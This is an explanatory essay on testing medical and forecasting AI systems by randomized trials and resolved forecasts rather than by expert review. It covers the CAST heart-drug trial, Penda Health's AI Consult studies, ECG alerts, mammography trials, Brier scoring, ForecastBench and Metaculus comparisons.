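No experiment can settle whether a paper is original or important enough for a conference, because those standards are expert opinions. These opinions are also unstable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with human papers on the same questions and hide who wrote each one, as METR did with patches. Even a non-specialist could see that both of the agents' papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected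 them without a review.

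## Randomized trials against expert review of medical AI

Doctors often learn what happened to a patient after a treatment, but never what would have happened to the same patient without it (the *counterfactual*). An expert who reads an AI system's advice can therefore only estimate how much difference the advice made.

A *randomized trial* gets around this by assigning people to options at random. If enough people take part, the groups will be similar in age, illness and everything else that affects recovery, including factors nobody has measured. If one group then does better by more than luck would explain, its option is responsible. A trial estimates an average effect, so it doesn't identify which patients benefited. Researchers also run trials of business and policy advice, but medicine has some of the clearest cases where a trial contradicted the experts.

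### Heart drugs that raised the death rate

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those who have them often are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, drugs could suppress the extra beats, and many cardiologists prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did so.

The researchers first gave each patient a drug openly and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 percent). The drugs suppressed the extra beats as expected but more than doubled the death rate.

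A cardiologist with 50 such patients on the drugs would have seen about four deaths in that time instead of two. Four deaths would not have seemed strange because all 50 patients had damaged hearts, and every patient's recordings showed fewer extra beats, so the drug appeared to be working. The experts mistakenly trusted this surrogate outcome, and more experience of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake.

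### Where expert opinion ranks

Many organizations that write medical guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which nobody assigned the treatments at random, usually starts at low. A panel then lowers the rating if, for example, the studies are small, biased or inconsistent, or if they measured a surrogate outcome. It can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large.

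GRADE treats expert opinion as an interpretation of evidence and gives it no level of its own. If a doctor recommends a drug because her last 40 patients did well on it, the evidence is how those patients did, which amounts to a weak observational study. An older scale from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine places expert opinion without critical appraisal at the lowest of its five levels.

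Under either system, the case for the heart drugs would have rated poorly before CAST, no matter how many cardiologists agreed with it. But experts using GRADE still have to decide which outcomes matter to patients, whether a trial's patients resemble their own, and whether a benefit is worth its side effects, because a trial alone can't settle these questions.

### Estimating a treatment rule from old records

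Trials take years, so developers of AI treatment rules have turned to *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of patients who received other treatment to estimate how a rule would perform. The best-known early example is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Every four hours, it recommends one of 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

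Komorowski and colleagues trained the system on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and tested it on about 79,000 more from other hospitals. They estimated that its choices would lead to better survival than the doctors' choices had. Patients who happened to receive the doses it would have recommended had the lowest death rate.

The estimate used *importance weighting*. Suppose a rule would give a high dose to all 1,000 patients of a certain kind, but doctors gave it to only 100 of them. Each of those 100 patients had a 10 percent chance of getting the high dose, so each counts ten times. If 20 of them died, the estimated death rate under the rule is 20 percent. This is a fair estimate only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patients' survival. If the doctors reserved the high dose for patients who looked worse in ways they didn't write down,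 the estimate will make the rule seem more dangerous than it is.

The chance that a patient's treatment matches a rule throughout shrinks with each decision. The AI Clinician's records covered up to 72 hours per patient, or 18 decisions. If doctors agreed with the rule 80 percent of the time at each decision, independently, about 180 of 10,000 patients would match it throughout. If they agreed half the time, the expected number would be 0.04. So the more unusual a rule is, the less researchers can learn about it from the records, even though unusual rules are the kind that need testing.

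Patients who match by a rare route also get very large weights. Researchers measure this problem with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 100 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 1.2. The estimate then depends almost entirely on whether that one patient lived.

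In their 2019 guidelines for this kind of research, Omer Gottesman and colleagues asked how large the effective sample was and whether the system had all the information the doctors had. Both questions apply to the AI Clinician. The low death rate among patients whose doses matched its recommendations is also weak evidence, because doctors may depart from a typical dose more often when a patient is doing badly.

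No published randomized trial seems to have tested whether patients live longer under the AI Clinician. Some of its developers later used written cases to test how AI dose suggestions affected 86 intensive-care doctors. The suggestions changed what the doctors prescribed, but written cases can't show who would have survived. The AI Clinician had tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressors. CLOVERS, a 2023 trial with 1,563 sepsis patients, compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors. By day 90, 14.0 percent of patients had died with less fluid and 14.9 percent with more, which was not a significant difference. CLOVERS didn't test the AI Clinician itself, which adjusts doses to each patient, but the results give no sign that its general tendency saves many lives.

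### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most of the patients. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit, but the officer still makes every decision. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer may want to read, and red for a serious concern that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

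In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who didn't, over 39,579 visits. (The abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups add up to the smaller number.) The study measured both expert judgment and outcomes. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing that the study involved an AI tool. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit to ask whether they felt better.

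The paper reports how much each type of error fell, and the approximate error rates below follow from those figures.

| Measure | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Error in ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Error in diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Error in treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |
| Patient not feeling better | 4.3% | 3.8% | 12% (not significant) |

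All four reductions in errors were statistically significant, but the difference in how patients felt was not (p = 0.23). Patients in both groups were about equally likely to make an unplanned return visit.

### Why better ratings might not mean healthier patients

The patient comparison may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Only about 39 percent of patients answered the call, or roughly 7,600 in each group. Even ignoring that each clinician saw many patients, a sample that size has 80 percent power only if the tool lowers the rate from 4.3 percent to about 3.4 percent. Detecting the difference Korom and colleagues observed would take about 24,000 answers per group.

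Another possibility is that most of the errors did little harm. The physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, but about 96 percent of the patients who answered felt better a week later. Many common illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does. Some errors also do harm that a call eight days later can't detect, such as an unnecessary antibiotic that encourages resistant bacteria.

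These two explanations are compatible. Suppose a treatment error doubles a patient's chance of still feeling ill. Cutting such errors from 57 to 49 percent of visits would then lower the share of patients who don't feel better from 4.3 to only 4.1 percent. A trial would need about 160,000 patients in each group to detect that difference. The phone calls are therefore almost no evidence against the tool, but they don't support it either.

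The raters may also have shared some of the tool's standards. They could judge only what the clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The biggest improvement was in history-taking, where raters couldn't distinguish a question the clinician didn't record from one never asked. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the visits, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 13 to 22 percent. They suggest that this could be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, because a language model had also coached the clinicians on their notes.

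Better notes probably don't explain the whole difference, because the physicians also found fewer wrong diagnoses and fewer inappropriate medicines. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but if their disagreements were random, they would make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one. The study's lack of independence is a more serious concern, because OpenAI funded it, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

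The patients' behaviour was also an imperfect measure. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9 percent against 12.3 percent), presumably because they got the medicine they wanted. If AI Consult leads clinicians to refuse unnecessary antibiotics, more patients may go to another clinic, and anyone judging by that outcome alone would count better care as a failure.

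### The trial that followed

A second, more independent trial started four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without a newer version of AI Consult. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, though two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

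The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted, without knowing whether the officer had used the tool. The outcome therefore also depended on expert judgment, but the experts judged what had happened to the patient.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (95 percent confidence interval, 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher). The direction of the difference changed because the researchers had randomized officers, not patients, and the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without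 it. If officers with the tool worked more often at clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw totals make the tool look worse than it is.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures". That is the adjusted figure. Slightly more patients in the AI group actually had failed treatments, but readers could easily take the figure to mean that fewer did.

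The physicians again preferred the care with AI Consult. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But counts of specific decisions showed no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, for example, 76 percent received antibiotics with the tool and 79 percent without it. That comparison included only 315 patients, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

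The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent. If the tool cuts failures by 23 percent, a trial of this size would still give a non-significant result about 72 percent of the time, allowing for the clustering of patients by officer. If the tool does nothing, the result would be non-significant 95 percent of the time. A non-significant result is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely with a useless tool as with one that cuts failures by 23 percent. The confidence interval is more informative because it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

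Two weeks may also be too short. WEMU describes a clinical officer who was ready to treat a four-month-old boy for a cold when AI Consult prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If missed, the defect might have caused no trouble for two weeks. One story can't establish how often this happens, but it shows the kind of benefit that a short trial would miss.

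### An alert that may save lives

Few trials of medical AI have tried to measure deaths. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol counted 88 published randomized trials of medical AI in 2024, none of which had deaths as its main outcome. Most measured something intermediate, such as whether a doctor found a polyp.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) was the first exception. An AI system read the electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) of 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, it warned the physician if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of the alert group had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a 95 percent confidence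 interval from 0.70 to 0.99.

A trial can test whether these alerts help even if they come with little explanation, because it compares deaths between groups. The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events* describes a message that the ECG indicated a high risk of mortality, followed by "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions." The message included no diagnosis or recommended treatment, so an expert who reviewed the alerts on paper might well have dismissed them. In the trial, the benefit was concentrated in patients with high-risk ECGs, as one would expect if the alerts caused it, and those patients received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group.

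One reason for caution is that the researchers don't know exactly how the alerts prevented deaths. The same 39 physicians also treated both groups, so if intensive-care beds were scarce, some of the extra attention for flagged patients might have come at the expense of the others. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review, notes that several of the researchers declared a financial interest in the system.

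A different trial of AI-read ECGs found no effect on deaths. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, an AI system looked for signs of weak pumping in hospital patients' hearts. The death rate was 4.3 percent with the system and 4.5 percent without it (hazard ratio 1.00). Physicians ordered heart ultrasounds for about 17 percent of patients in both groups, so the system's reports apparently didn't change what they did, and without such a change even accurate predictions couldn't help patients.

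*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a more recent review, still lists only one randomized trial whose main result was fewer deaths, the Taiwanese alert trial. Until another hospital system repeats it, the trial is good but not conclusive evidence that the alerts save lives.

### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to repeat the alert trial with 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the death rates in the two groups, the number of patients they need in each group is roughly

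patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first bracket is the same as in the formula for Go and chess matches. For a fall from 4.3 to 3.6 percent, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0412 + 0.0347) / 0.000049, which gives about 12,100 patients per group.

The original trial had about 8,000 patients per group, which gives 62 percent power for that difference. In a trial this size, a fall in the death rate of less than about 0.6 percentage points would not have been significant. So if the alerts really lower the rate by 0.3 points, any significant estimate of the benefit would be at least twice the true value. First positive trials often overstate benefits in this way, which is a good reason to expect a smaller effect in the next one.

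The table applies the same formula to the differences observed in several trials. Adjusting for clustering, which the table does not do, would raise the numbers for AI Consult. The last row is for a trial of mammogram screening in Sweden.

| Outcome | Difference to detect | Needed per group | Actual number per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 90 days, ECG alerts | 4.3% to 3.6% | 12,100 | 8,000 |
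| Not feeling better, first AI Consult study | 4.3% to 3.8% | 24,400 | 7,600 |
| Treatment failure, second AI Consult trial | 2.0% to 1.54% (adjusted estimate) | 12,900 | 4,700 |
| Cancer between screenings, Swedish trial | 0.176% to 0.155% | 590,000 | 53,000 |

Detecting differences in rare outcomes requires very large trials. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers on the second AI Consult trial, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That is far more than treatment failures would require based on the table, even after allowing for clustering. He may have meant hospitalizations and deaths, since Agweyu and colleagues say these rarer events would require more than 100,000 patients. The team decided not to extend the trial.

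Expert ratings are attractive partly because they require far fewer patients than measuring health outcomes does. The physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, so a few thousand rated visits were enough to detect an improvement. But needing fewer patients is useful only if the errors that physicians count lead to worse health.

### Mammograms and the cancers that screening misses

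In breast screening, interval cancers are a measure closer to patients' health than expert ratings are. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear mammogram but before the next screening. Some of these cancers left faint signs on the earlier image. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026) describes a review of studies that ran AI systems on such earlier images. The systems flagged anywhere from about 5 to 78 percent of the interval cancers. Even the highest figure doesn't show that the women would have been diagnosed earlier, because a radiologist might have dismissed the flag.

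The MASAI trial tested AI in actual screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. Nordic Life Science's *AI* reports that radiologists in this group had 44 percent fewer images to read and found 29 percent more cancers, without more false alarms.

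Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed almost 106,000 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Theirs was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one, and they would accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 percent higher. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the AI method narrowly passed.

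ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. This overstates the result, since the trial didn't establish any reduction. It did give good evidence that one radiologist can safely read many of the images that used to need two, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce.

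Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. The reported rates imply that the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening than the control group (338 against 262), but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Higher sensitivity is therefore a surrogate for what women want from screening, a lower risk of dying from breast cancer, which the trial has not measured.

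A newer Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tested what to do when an AI system and radiologists disagree. Radiologists had found nothing on the mammograms of 59,810 women, but an AI system rated 4,555 of them at high risk of having a cancer the mammogram had missed. The researchers randomly assigned 1,315 of these women to an offer of an MRI scan or ordinary screening. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common with MRI. Over 27 months, there were 5 cases per 1,000 women with MRI and 26 with ordinary screening, according to UA.News' *Sweden*. Early detection failure includes interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 millimetres and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes.

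Among women the AI system rated low-risk, the rate was just under 3 per 1,000. The system had therefore found a group at much higher risk than the radiologists' "clear" result suggested. But the trial only compared MRI with no MRI among women the system had picked, so it doesn't show whether the system is better than another way of choosing women for MRI, such as breast density. It also has no results on deaths yet.

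### When a trial can't settle the question

A trial is unethical if there is already good evidence that one of the options is worse for patients, but experts can be too quick to assume that one is. Some doctors objected to giving heart patients a placebo in CAST, but the placebo turned out to be safer. In the first AI Consult study, the tool also ran for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain, died after the tool had raised several red alerts. The case is disturbing, but a single death could not show that the alerts would help on average. A reasonable safeguard is an independent board that reviews results during the trial and can stop it early, as happened with CAST.

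Trials can also be too slow. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its interval cancer results came almost five years later. Researchers can use earlier measures in the meantime, or combine several into a "surrogate index", but CAST shows why experts need to check whether changing the early measure will change the later outcome. A correlation between the two is not enough, so an expert reviewer should look for earlier trials in which a treatment affected both.

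AI models raise a further problem because developers replace them often. The second AI Consult trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results appeared in the summer of 2026. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the findings are specific to that version. A new model might give better advice or make new mistakes.

Part of the old evidence can still apply. Penda could run a new model silently on recent notes and compare its advice with the tested model's. The trial remains relevant where the advice is the same. Experts could then concentrate on visits where the two models disagree, looking especially for advice that could seriously hurt someone, which is often easier to recognize than a slight improvement. In the second trial, the physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If the models rarely disagree, off-policy evaluation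 also becomes more reliable, because the new model would give the same advice for most past visits.

Reviewers also need to check whether the advice suits the clinic. Penda had to stop AI Consult from recommending tests that its clinics didn't offer, a problem that a reviewer who knew only the medicine might have missed. Reviewers should also check that clinicians will see the alerts and have time to act on them. In the first study's opening month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as clinicians who couldn't.

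If a new version of a model often gives different advice from the old one, comparing their advice can't establish that patients will do better. But a clinic can randomize which clinicians get each new version by changing their login settings, and keep recording patient outcomes. One clinic network may be too small to detect a modest change in deaths, but it could notice a large increase in treatment failures and go back to the old version.

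## Forecasts that have been resolved

Once the date in a forecasting question has passed, anyone can compare the forecast with what happened, without running a trial. But most serious forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. Suppose an AI system gives an event an 80 percent chance and a specialist gives it 60 percent. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of the AI system's forecast is 80/60, or about 1.3. If it doesn't, the ratio is 20/40, or 0.5. Deciding whether the system or the specialist is the better forecaster takes many questions and a fair way to score the forecasts.

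### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best (lowest) score on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. If she says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100 percent, she can expect 0.30, and if she says 50 percent, 0.25. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *q* can expect p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If the errors were not squared, she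 could expect 0.42 by saying 70 percent but only 0.30 by saying 100 percent, so she would get a better score by exaggerating.

Good forecasts need both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In an invented example, 30 of 100 events happen, and three people forecast all of them:

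| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated | Discriminates | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% for every event | Yes | No | 0.21 |
| Ben | 50% for a group of 50, of which 25 happen, and 10% for the rest, of which 5 happen | Yes | Yes | 0.17 |
| Cleo | 100% for Ben's first group and 0% for the rest | No | Yes | 0.30 |

Cleo sorts the events as well as Ben does, but she is so overconfident that she scores worse than Ana, who doesn't sort them at all. A program can fix Cleo's overconfidence fairly easily by looking up how often her past forecasts of 100 percent came true and replacing new ones with that rate, 50 percent, but no such correction can help Ana. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of studies by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a correction of this kind improved AI systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

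### How many questions a contest needs

Skilled forecasters often differ by very little. If the difference between two forecasters' scores on the same question has a standard deviation of 0.15 (an assumed figure), and one is better by 0.01 on average, then the number of questions needed for 80 percent power is

questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.01² ≈ 1,760

With 100 questions, a contest can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.04.

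The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about oil prices, shipping and inflation may all depend on whether one war ends, so a forecaster who guesses right about the war beats her rival on all ten. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of questions is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 1,760 questions provide about as much information as 480 independent ones.

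### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts over almost 20 years and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and that the experts rated how likely each one was. (Some accounts give a total of more than 82,000 predictions, probably because they count the three ratings separately.)

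On average, the experts were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. People often summarize this as experts doing no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, a metaphor for random guessing.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, objects that other people did worse than the experts, so the study gives no reason to ask a random member of the public instead. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* points out that the average also hides a large difference between two groups of experts. Tetlock called those who explained everything with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". The hedgehogs did worse than guessing, while the foxes did better and sometimes beat the simple rules.

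The questions also affect how hard it is to beat guessing. For example, Tetlock asked whether economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between. If growth had fallen into each range about equally often in the past, knowing a country's history would hardly help, and experts would need to know what was different this time. Politics also doesn't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, because its cues are unreliable and feedback is slow.

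Some people forecast well, at least over shorter periods. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a tournament that a research agency of the American intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015, with hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team and called its best members *superforecasters*. Mellers and colleagues later found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well at 300 days ahead as ordinary participants could at 60.

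### AI systems against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics, and its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes the first results, in which superforecasters beat the best language models. By October 2025, the gap in Brier scores had narrowed to 0.02 (0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5).

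In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for the top system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41. This is consistent with equal accuracy, but the test may have had too little data to detect a difference. The institute would need a non-inferiority test, like the one in the Swedish mammogram trial, to show that the system is at most slightly worse than superforecasters.

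The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The superforecasters made them in 2024 on a set of 200 questions, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the questions that newer systems answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself warns that its estimate becomes less reliable over time and has promised a new round of human forecasts.

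Cassi AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. However, forecasters are given the market price on these questions, and that price is already a good forecast. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price, and that none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A program that only repeated the price would therefore have outscored most of them, so a high rank on these questions doesn't show that a system has judgment of its own.

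Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which a team of ten "Pros" with excellent records answers the same new questions as a team of AI bots. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the tournament's other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team by being lucky on the questions used in the comparison. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome.

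| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

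A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did (49 percent instead of 60, for example). Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a shortfall of about 1 percent over 99 questions in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a smaller difference for the summer, though the interval means either team could be ahead by up to about 6 percent. Individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

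An AI system also won Metaculus's seasonal Cup on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours on it. The result is less informative than the matches against the Pros because, with hundreds of entrants, the winner is usually lucky as well as good. The three AI systems in the top five may also use similar language models and so be right or wrong together, in which case their results are weaker evidence than three independent successes would be.

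Rankings in an open contest also depend on who counts as a competitor. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but only 54 of them had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The bot also ranked 33rd among those 54.

Together, the results suggest that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. When such a system's forecast on one of these questions differs from a specialist's, the specialist can't dismiss it as a guess. But neither one's track record is strong enough on its own to establish which forecast is right.

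### Tests on past questions

Waiting for new questions to resolve is slow, so developers often *backtest* a system by asking it about events that have already happened. The test is valid only if the system does not already know the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), by Paleka and colleagues, describes several ways this goes wrong.

The simplest problem with testing a model on resolved forecasts is that its training data may include reports of the event. Telling the model to ignore that information doesn't help much. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the answers and models trained without them.

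Search engines can also reveal the answer, even when developers restrict results to pages from before the event, because websites update old articles and the choice of results can be a clue. Paleka and colleagues show a search about 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the US Capitol, that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article didn't mention the attack, but the search engine had ranked it highly because of what happened that day.

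The choice of questions can also leak information. If someone collects resolved questions in 2026 and includes "Will this happen before 2040?", the answer must be yes, because a no could not be certain until 2040. Developers who write questions from later news reports create a subtler bias. If a company shuts down, journalists write less about it, so the test will contain fewer questions about its later results than a forecaster would have faced at the time.

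A small leak can matter when the claimed advantage is small. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a Brier score of 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median, and found leaked information in 1.65 percent of search results. If the system read 20 results for each question (an invented number) and the leaks were spread at random, about 28 percent of the questions would have had at least one. If leaks improved the score on those questions by an average of 0.011, they would account for the whole lead. Even without leaks, reliably detecting a difference of 0.003 would take about 19,600 questions by the earlier formula.

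In another backtest, an AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. But the developers had corrected the system's calibration and not the crowd's, and without the correction the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Backtests are still useful for choosing between two versions of a system, since leaks may help both about equally. They are much weaker evidence that a system beats people, who forecast without any leaks.

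### When outcomes corrected the experts on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems then achieved:

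| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios would give a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the domain experts. This greatly overstates the evidence, because all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models and so are closer to one independent result than to four.

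The domain experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' had been $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but the experts did so by more. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters had in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

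As in Tetlock's study, individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or continued the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either.

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's prize problems that year. In September, OpenAI announced a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. A single miss doesn't prove much, because events given a 5 percent chance should happen about 5 percent of the time, and errors about AI tend to be correlated. But repeated misses in the same direction are a good reason to discount a forecaster's doubts about AI progress, even if that forecaster is excellent at predicting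 elections.

### From months to decades

People who want advice about the distant future often turn to forecasters with good short-range records. Participants in the 2022 tournament made short-range forecasts and also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between their short-range accuracy and their estimates of those risks were all close to zero.

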